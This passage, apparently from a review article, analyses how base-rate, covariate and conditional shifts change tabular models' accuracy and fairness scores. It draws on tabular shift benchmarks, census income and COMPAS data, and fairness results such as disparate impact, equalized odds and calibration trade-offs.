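| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

In the last case, the researchers produced a shift in inputs artificially by changing the age mix within one state, because they found few natural examples.

The seven training sources give 169 source-target pairs. Among pairs with a drop of more than eight points, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text says these percentages are based on 169 pairs with large drops, but the appendix gives 169 as the total number of pairs. The percentages would be consistent with 41 and 33 pairs out of 47 with large drops.

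In a larger set of experiments, an income model trained in California lost more than five points in 14 of 50 other places, and one trained in South Dakota lost that much in nine. Including models trained in Connecticut and Massachusetts, 69 of 200 pairs of training and test places had such a drop, and a change in P(Y|X), the relation between features and income, accounted for most of the drop in 67 of them. This suggests that income models often transfer between states without a large loss, and that when they do fail, that relation has usually changed.

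Elsewhere, changes in the inputs mattered more. They accounted for most of the drop in the majority of affected pairs for accident models trained in California, Florida or Minnesota. They also accounted for most of it when a public insurance model from 2010 was tested on later data, in both New York and California. This is surprising, because the main expansion of Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, happened in between. But opposite changes in different groups can cancel out in DISDE, so changes to the eligibility rules may still have had a large effect.

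### English proficiency in Puerto Rico

The move from California to Puerto Rico shows how a missing column can cause a conditional shift. Liu and colleagues first looked for the groups of people whose outcomes differed most between the two places. They trained one model on each place, weighting the records towards the kinds of people found in both, and used a small decision tree to describe where the models disagreed. The models disagreed most about college-educated people working roughly full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

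These jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a column for English proficiency. The drop shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Both experiments had the same people, incomes and base-rate change. A large base-rate change therefore doesn't have to cause a large drop if the model has a feature that reveals the change.

The result doesn't prove that language explains the difference in income, because a column for English proficiency also helps to tell Puerto Ricans from Californians. If the new model predicted low incomes for nearly everyone with poor English, it would correct for a lower base rate in Puerto Rico without learning much about individuals. We can't rule this out from the published accuracies, because they come without base rates. If 15% of Puerto Rican workers earned over $50,000 (an invented figure), always predicting $50,000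 or less would be 85% accurate, better than either model. Reporting true positive and true negative rates before and after adding the column would show what the column changed.

The same column made no significant difference for the move from California to South Dakota, where language is a less likely obstacle. In another test, the researchers added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the training data. Accuracy improved more when they chose those records from the group where the models disagreed most than when they chose them at random.

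### Signs of a constant answer in WhyShift

WhyShift doesn't list a majority-class predictor among its 22 methods either, but some of its scores may indicate how well one would do. In the address task, an outlier-resistant version of DRO scored 76.3% in Mississippi and 78.6% in Hawaii. Its Hawaii score was the same in all ten runs, as would happen if the model gave everyone the same answer. XGBoost's score fell from 80.0% in Mississippi to 71.2% in Hawaii.

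If this reading is right, the base-rate change made it slightly easier to score well by always giving the same answer, yet XGBoost still lost almost nine points. This supports the conclusion that relations learned in Mississippi didn't hold in Hawaii. The reading also affects how to interpret the method ranking. Liu and colleagues cite the DRO methods' first place in Hawaii as an example of how rankings vary between shifts, but those methods may have ranked first by ignoring the features.

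In the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, by contrast, the same DRO method fell from 80.6% to 59.4%, again without any variation in the second score, while XGBoost fell from 85.8% to 70.1%. If the DRO method was giving a constant answer, public insurance is about 20 points more common among the Louisianans in the data than among the Nebraskans. A base-rate change of that size could account for much of XGBoost's drop.

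Training on equal numbers of positives and negatives had mixed effects, as expected if the direction of the base-rate change matters. It lowered XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.7% to 64.9%, probably because it made the model predict high incomes more often in a place where incomes are lower. For accident models trained in California, it raised the average accuracy in 13 other states from 79.8% to 85.4%.

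Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy in the training part is often a poor guide to accuracy in the shifted part. Across methods and settings, it explained 84% of the variance in shifted accuracy for the artificial age shift, 19% for Puerto Rico and 4% for road accidents in Oregon. Each figure comes from comparing models within one source-target pair, so differences between tasks can't inflate it. However, the comparisons include badly tuned settings that nobody would use in practice.

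### Two ways to divide the same drop

The two benchmark teams seem to disagree about what causes drops in accuracy. Gardner and colleagues emphasize base rates, find no clear relation between the size of the drop and changes in P(Y|X), and suggest that changes in the inputs may explain most of the rest of it. Liu and colleagues attribute most large drops to changes in P(Y|X).

Some of the disagreement comes from the way TableShift measures a change in P(Y|X). Gardner and colleagues pass records from the training and shifted parts through a neural network trained on the training part, then compare the network's internal activations. The activations depend on the features but not on the outcomes in the shifted part, so the measure can't provide evidence against conditional shift. In the invented conditional-shift version of State B, for example, the features have the same distribution as in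 State A, so the measure would be zero even though everyone's risk had doubled.

The suggestion that inputs explain the rest is also weak. It relies on a correlation of 0.99 between this measure and a separate measure of change in the inputs. Both measures are in the tens of billions for the two intensive-care tasks and far lower for the other 13, so those two tasks alone could produce the correlation.

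The remaining disagreement is largely about how to classify drops in performance. DISDE has no separate base-rate term, so a drop that counts as a base-rate effect in one analysis can count as a conditional shift in the other. In WhyShift's artificial age shift, the base rate almost certainly rises, since few people under 25 earn $50,000. DISDE attributes that whole drop to inputs. In Puerto Rico, the base rate has probably fallen, and DISDE attributes most of the drop to P(Y|X). A regression on base-rate differences would treat the two cases alike.

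The benchmarks also use models trained on different populations. A TableShift income model learns from nine of the ten census regions, while a WhyShift model learns from one state. For a national firm, TableShift's small losses in New England are a better guide than WhyShift's large losses in Puerto Rico.

### Changing the proportions on purpose

Neither benchmark controls the base rate. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) does, by resampling records to vary the outcome proportions. It has more than 500 source-target pairs, drawn from image, text and tabular data. The features within each outcome may also change, so the pairs don't satisfy strict label shift. Garg, Erickson and colleagues tested 13 adaptation methods, which, unlike the methods in TableShift, can use unlabelled records from the new population.

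Many of these methods failed when the proportions changed. Garg and colleagues then added two steps. During training, they balanced the outcomes, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. After training, they estimated the new proportions and adjusted the model's outputs to match. These steps often added two to ten points of accuracy when the proportions changed a lot, and made little difference when the proportions stayed the same. An outdated base rate therefore caused a good part of the failure, and developers can correct it if they have unlabelled records from the place where people will use the model.

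### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are newer than TableShift and WhyShift. The broadest comparison so far is *Beyond IID*, from June 2026, which tested three of them against eight other models on 142 datasets. The foundation models did best on small datasets and on random splits, and were competitive on chronological splits with up to 100,000 training records. Tree-based models and ordinary neural networks were still better when the test set consisted of groups that weren't in the training data, such as other hospitals or countries.

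Base-rate changes probably had little to do with that last result. For classification tasks with new groups, the researchers chose splits that kept the outcome proportions in training and testing as similar as possible. They also rotated the groups through the test set, so gains and losses from different base rates tend to cancel. This makes the comparison more informative about learned patterns, but less like a real move to one new hospital, where the base rate may be quite different. The chronological splits were not balanced in this way. None of the 11 models was a constant baseline, which gives the same answer for every case, so the rankings show which model did best but not whether it beat such a baseline.

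The results for large datasets need more caution because two of the three foundation models ran only on datasets with up to 100,000 training records. The researchers filled in the missing results with a random forest's scores, which partly explains the two models' low rank on larger data.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied what happens when the proportions of groups differ between training and test data. In a simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small ones the other 10%, while all four were equally common in the test data. The foundation model TabPFN averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% on the worst one. If that group had two equally common outcomes, always predicting the same one would have scored 50%.

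TabPFN predicts by weighting the labelled training records and adding up the weights for each outcome. For test records from the small groups, typically only 23% of the weight went to training records from the same group. The researchers retrained a small component that controls these weights, about 0.016% of the model, to improve performance on the worst group. The typical share then rose to 56%, and accuracy on the worst group improved on average across five benchmarks and also in the census income task.

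This method may work partly by protecting against base-rate changes. It isn't given the true groups, so it clusters similar records separately among positives and negatives. It then trains the model for the worst possible mixture of those clusters, and a mixture dominated by positive clusters has a higher base rate than the training data. Scores for the worst group therefore can't show whether the model learned more about small groups or relies less on the training base rate. A test that changes the group sizes but keeps the overall base rate fixed would separate the two explanations.

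A more direct approach is to correct the predictions themselves. According to Kim and colleagues, DistPFN, another 2026 method, adjusts a foundation model's predicted probabilities for label shift at test time without retraining the model. Like the odds correction, this adjustment relies on strict label shift.

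## What do base-rate changes do to findings about fairness?

Accuracy pools everyone in a table, but fairness measures compare groups, so they depend on each group's own base rate. The confusion-matrix method's formula for the share of records that a model classifies as positive also applies within a single group:

rate of positive predictions = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Here p, TPR and FPR are measured within the group. Disparate impact is the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, so it depends on both groups' base rates, even if the model has the same TPR and FPR in each group.

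The effect can be large in the Adult split between people born in the United States and people born elsewhere. Suppose an income model finds 60% of high earners and wrongly classifies 7% of everyone else as high earners, and that these rates are the same for white and non-white people in both parts of the split.

| | Training part | Shifted part |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, white people | 26.9% | 17.4% |
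| Base rate, non-white people | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| Positive predictions, white people | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Positive predictions, non-white people | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| Disparate impact | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Equalized odds | holds | holds |
| Precision, white people | 76% | 64% |
| Precision, non-white people | 58% | 72% |

The model favours white people in the training part and non-white people in the shifted part, as measured by disparate impact. But within each racial group, the model is as likely to classify high earners correctly in the shifted part as in the training part, and the same is true of low earners.

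Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this situation in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, where P(X|Y) stays fixed within each group while the groups' base rates change by different amounts. They prove that equalized odds carries over exactly from the old data to the new, while disparate impact and equal precision between groups may not. The real Adult split probably doesn't meet their condition, because "non-white" describes largely different people in its two parts.

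They also prove that *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of positive predictions and so a disparate impact of 1, rarely survives such a change. If a fixed model satisfies it before and after, then either the model is no better than guessing or

(TPR₁ − FPR₁) · change in p₁ = (TPR₂ − FPR₂) · change in p₂

In Adult, the base rate falls by 9.5 points for white people and rises by 9.1 points for non-white people. For any model that beats guessing in both groups, one side of the equation is then negative and the other positive, so the model cannot satisfy demographic parity in both parts while its TPR and FPR stay fixed.

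Correcting the model's disparate impact in the training part can therefore worsen it in the shifted part. Suppose a developer lowers the cut-off for non-white people until their TPR is 72% and their FPR is 13%. Disparate impact becomes 1.00 in the training part but 1.64 in the shifted part, further from 1 than the uncorrected model's 1.18 there.

### When predictions stay the same

A model's predictions depend only on the features, so if P(Y|X) changes and the features don't, disparate impact stays the same, however much the base rate moves. The three versions of State B illustrate this. Suppose two groups both start like State A, and a model flags everyone without a degree as out of work. One group then changes, and the other stays the same.

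| Changed group | Before | Covariate shift | Conditional shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share the model flags | 20% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Flagged share divided by that of the unchanged group | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| True positive rate (60% in the unchanged group) | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (16% in the unchanged group) | 16% | 52.5% | 10% | 16% |

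Equalized odds still holds only under label shift. Under conditional shift, the groups' false positive rates differ, although the model still flags the same share of each group. A researcher who measured only flagged shares would miss that unemployment had doubled in one group. Under covariate shift, error rates and flagged shares both differ greatly between the groups, although the predicted probabilities are still correct for everyone.

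### The loss of fairness in seven splits

Singh and colleagues report that fairness "suffered a lot" when they tested their models on shifted data. They measured fairness only by disparate impact. Their published base rates are enough to calculate how much disparate impact would have changed for a model with fixed error rates. The table does this for the invented model, which has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 7% in every group. It also gives the ratio of the groups' base rates, which is the disparate impact of a perfect model.

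| Dataset | Groups compared | Perfect model | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Black / white | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Mexico | Young / old | 1.33 → 1.32 | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Adult | Non-white / white | 0.52 → 1.32 | 0.68 → 1.18 |
| Bank Marketing | Under 25 / older | 1.69 → 3.01 | 1.31 → 2.19 |
| Africa | Women / men | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Medical spending | Black / white | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
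| German Credit | Women / men | 0.91 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.79 |

Changes in base rates could explain a large loss of fairness in Bank Marketing. They could also explain some of the loss in German Credit, but that figure is based on seven people recorded as women in an unreliable sex column. In Adult and the Africa data, the changes move the invented model's fairness score closer to 1, so the model would look fairer after the shift. In the other three datasets, the score barely changes. If fairness fell a lot in most of the datasets, the models' error rates must have changed too.

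The choice of model also had a large effect on fairness before any shift. On the mortgage data, logistic regression had a disparate impact of 0.25 and gradient boosting 0.95. A model with equal error rates in both groups would score between 0.91 and 1 on this data, so the base rates can't explain the 0.25. In Bank Marketing, two of the four models were biased against young customers and the other two against older ones.

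Singh and colleagues also tried reweighing, which changes the weights of training records so that the outcome is no longer related to group membership. It substantially reduced bias on familiar data, and they describe similar trends on the shifted data. In Adult, however, it corrects for a racial income gap that reverses in the shifted part, so it could overcorrect there, like the lower cut-off above.

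### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Unequal base rates also make two kinds of fairness incompatible: calibration within each group and equal treatment of people with the same outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) expresses equal treatment as two balance conditions. Actual positives should receive the same average score in every group, and so should actual negatives.

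Call these two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p · a + (1 − p) · b = p

and therefore p = b / (1 − a + b). If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The exception is a perfect model, with a = 1 and b = 0, for which the fraction becomes 0/0 and p can take any value. Groups with different base rates can't otherwise satisfy all three conditions.

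Ding and colleagues cite *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) for the corresponding result about error rates. In the Adult table, for example, the model has the same TPR and FPR for everyone, but in the training part 76% of its positive predictions for white people are correct, compared with 58% for non-white people. The conflict matters in practice because Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, presented calibration as evidence that its risk score was fair. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) warns that a developer can make a manipulated score look calibrated by ignoring some of the available information.

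A base-rate change can make a calibrated model's scores too high for one group and too low for another. Suppose a calibrated income model gives a white person and a non-white person in Adult each a 40% chance of high income. If P(X|Y) stays fixed within each group, correcting the odds for each group's new base rate changes these chances to 28% and 55%, respectively, in the shifted part. A lender who kept using the 40% scores would overestimate the white person's chance and underestimate the non-white person's.

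### Income thresholds, states and years

Ding and colleagues varied the base rate for the same people by moving the income threshold in their reconstruction of Adult from about $6,000 to $70,000. They retrained their models at each threshold, and both accuracy and the size of the fairness violations varied substantially. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high thresholds, there were so few positives that true positive rates were difficult to compare between groups.

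The usual $50,000 threshold also makes group accuracies misleading, because a model can be right more often for a disadvantaged group simply when fewer of its members earn that much. Always predicting a low income would be right for about 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A logistic regression was right for 85%, 91.4% and 92.7%, so it improves on this by about nine points overall but by less than four for each of the two groups.

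Ding and colleagues then compared states, using the newer census data. LFR, a method for reducing unfairness, lowered the racial gap in positive predictions by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the cut-offs for each race lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. When they moved models between states, the racial gap could grow or shrink, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in one state might not in another.

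The racial gap in positive predictions was much steadier over time than across states. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness correction. They leave open why it varied more across states.

This gap may have stayed steady partly because it doesn't depend on outcomes. If the mix of jobs, ages and education in each racial group changes little in four years, a fixed model will make almost the same predictions. Meanwhile, rising wages push more people over $50,000, which affects accuracy. Under this explanation, the steady gap reflects steady features and doesn't show that the model remained equally good at recognizing high earners in both groups. The paper's comparison of a model for 1994 with one for 2018 fits this caution, since the gap between white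 and Black true positive rates grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. The rates were 58.0% and 46.5% in 1994, and 66.5% and 51.7% in 2018.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large such gaps can become. Under label shift within each of two groups, their limit on the gap in positive predictions is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ |change in p| · |TPR − FPR|

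where the sum runs over the groups. For the Adult model with the lower cut-off for non-white people, this allows a gap of about ten points, which is also the actual gap. For the uncorrected model, it allows 16.7 points, while the actual gap is only 3.0, because the two groups' rates first move towards each other and then cross. The formula contains the size of each change but not its direction.

For covariate shift, the limit is

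new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √(β · (1 − β) · Var(ω))

Here β is a group's original rate of positive predictions, and ω is the ratio of each feature combination's new frequency in that group to its old frequency. Groups with β near 50% are the most sensitive. In the covariate-shift version of State B, the term under the sum is 40 percentage points, which equals the rise in the share of people the model flags, from 20% to 60%.

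Chen and colleagues compared both limits with census data on men's and women's incomes. In a statistical test, changes between states scored 0.255 for race and 0.00013 for the outcome. Changes within states from 2014 to 2018 scored 0.1 for the outcome and less than 0.01 for every feature. Chen and colleagues therefore treated changes between states as approximate covariate shift and changes between years as approximate label shift. The second choice is doubtful, because a conditional shift, for example from rising wages, could equally change the outcome while leaving the features nearly unchanged.

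The limit for years overestimated the real change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. The limit for states was useful only at some cut-offs. In one of their examples, a gap between men and women also grew from 2014 to 2018, so the stability that Ding and colleagues found for race in a national model doesn't extend to every group and state.

### Equalized odds across states

*Context matters for fairness* measures equalized odds, which can't be affected when only the groups' base rates change. The researchers trained a model on each state's 2019 income data and tested it on the other states, then compared these models with a national model that excluded the state being tested. Gaps in error rates between racial groups varied widely, and the national model generally had smaller gaps than the state models. This variation is stronger evidence of real differences in performance than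 variation in disparate impact would be.

Corrections for unfairness reduced the gaps overall, but not equally for every group or state. After correction, the national model still had unusually large gaps between Black and white people in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. Chance could explain the gap in Montana, where the data include only 20 Black people. At the statewide base rate, about six of them would earn over $50,000, so a different prediction for one of those six would change the true positive rate by about 17 points. Missouri has about 2,200 Black people in the data, so chance is a much weaker explanation there.

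A low base rate in the training data can also make a model look fair simply because it rarely predicts "yes". The model trained on data from Puerto Rico, where only 12% of workers earn over $50,000, had small gaps between groups in the share of high earners it missed. The researchers call this suspicious because the model classified high earners in the protected groups as low earners. A model that predicts "no" for everyone satisfies equalized odds exactly, so a model that predicts "no" for nearly everyone comes close to satisfying it.

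The researchers also conclude that a state's similarity to other states helps predict fairness in that state. Their summary only weakly supports this. The combined error-rate gap is 0.35 in North Carolina, the state most similar to the others, and 0.30 in Massachusetts, the least similar.

The choice of where to apply a correction is separate from the choice of where to train. Ding and colleagues found that training a model and adjusting its cut-offs separately in each state gave 80.2% accuracy nationally, compared with 79.2% for a single national adjustment. Both left a racial gap of less than one point. These results favour state-level corrections when a model is used in the state where it was corrected, but they don't show that it would be fair elsewhere.

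### Training for fairness under shift

*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method meant to make demographic parity more robust to distribution shift. During training, the method finds the small change in a neural network's weights that would most raise each group's average prediction, and penalizes that rise. The table shows the percentage-point gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions on the census income task.

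| Method | 2016 → 2018 | Michigan → California | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.26 | 5.22 | 3.82 |
| Penalty on the gap itself | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.66 |
| Adversarial training | 2.41 | 1.04 | 2.13 |
| Weight perturbation | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.88 |

Adversarial training trains a second network to predict a person's sex from the model's predictions. In California, it left a smaller gap than weight perturbation but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Between years, the new method's gap was 35% smaller than its best rival's. On a random split of the same kind of data, that advantage shrank to 12%, well within the variation between runs, and the simple penalty did slightly better on the employment task.

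Jiang and colleagues take the smaller advantage as evidence that their method helps specifically with shift. But the plain network's gap was larger on the random split than on the split between years, so the move to 2018 doesn't seem to have made the model less fair. The move to California is a better test, and the method didn't perform best there.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) varies the groups' sizes instead. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The overall rate stays constant only if the model satisfies demographic parity. This test keeps each group's features and outcomes fixed, so the groups' base rates don't change.

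One training method combines models fitted to the same records, each with different group weights. It keeps the overall rate of positive predictions near a chosen target for a wide range of group sizes. Researchers trained it on Californians and tested it on 11 other states, where white people made up 68% to 95% of residents.

| Method | Accuracy | Average racial gap | Largest distance from target in any state |
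|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Fairness constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Stability method | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |

Ordinary corrections narrowed the racial gap but made the overall rate less predictable from state to state. The stability method improved both, though the rate still varied somewhat, which Taturyan and colleagues attribute to differences between states other than group size.

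However, a constant rate of positive predictions isn't always desirable. In the 2019 data, about 44% of workers in California and 28% in Arkansas earned over $50,000. A model that predicted high incomes equally often in both states would have to get the number of high earners wrong in at least one. A constant rate is better suited to a programme meant to reach a similar share of people everywhere than to a forecast of people's incomes.

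### Fairness measures that follow the base rate

Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, argue that predictions should follow each group's changing base rate. They use a criterion called *proportional equality*, which compares two ratios:

|p₁ / p₂ − q₁ / q₂|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' base rates, and q₁ and q₂ are their rates of positive predictions. A score of zero is best. In COMPAS, the recorded reoffending rates for people screened in 2013 were 32.7% for white defendants and 48.6% for Black defendants, a ratio of 0.67. For people screened in 2014, the rates were 63.6% and 70.6%, a ratio of 0.90. A model whose positive prediction rates stayed at the 2013 ratio would score 0.23 on the 2014 data.

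Biswas and Mukherjee's method, CAPE, trains several models for each group on samples with different base rates. It then estimates each group's current base rate from new records without outcomes, and picks the model whose share of positive predictions is closest to that estimate. In their tests on COMPAS and the medical spending data, CAPE gave proportionally equal predictions and performed well on other measures. The estimates rely on P(X|Y) staying fixed within each group.

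Asiaee and Aryan's method also estimates each group's new base rate without outcomes, but it then corrects the predicted probabilities and chooses new cut-offs to restore demographic parity. If one group's base rate rises, CAPE lets that group's share of positive predictions rise too, while Asiaee and Aryan's method is designed to make the groups' shares equal again.

Proportional equality compares only group totals, so a model that flagged the right share of each group at random would get a perfect score. The base rates can also be wrong. In COMPAS, the reoffending rate among white people nearly doubles in a year, which is unlikely to reflect a change in behaviour. Someone who reoffends counts as a positive immediately, but someone who doesn't may need a full follow-up period before counting as a negative. If the file leaves out people whose follow-up was incomplete, reoffenders will make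 up too large a share of the later records.

### Misleading about the model, real for the people

A fairness measure that changes with base rates can mislead someone comparing training methods. In the Adult example, a disparate impact of 1.18 might lead a developer to raise the cut-off for non-white people. The model would then miss a larger share of non-white high earners than of white high earners, although it had missed equal shares before. Equalized odds avoids this mistake when P(X|Y) is stable within each group.

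But a model can harm more people in one group even when its error rates stay equal across groups. Suppose a bank lends only to people whom the Adult model classifies as high earners. The model satisfies equalized odds in both the training part and the shifted part. Yet among every 1,000 non-white people, the bank wrongly turns away 56 high earners in the training part and 92 in the shifted part. Among every 1,000 white people, the number falls from 108 to 70.

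A falling base rate can also harm a group. Biswas and Mukherjee warn about a group whose reoffending rate drops sharply while courts keep using a model trained at the old rate. If a model has a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 30%, and the base rate falls from 70.6% to 48.6%, the share of flagged people who would not have reoffended roughly doubles, from 16% to 33%. The error rates haven't changed, but a judge who trusts a flag as much as before will detain many more people by mistake for every one detained correctly.
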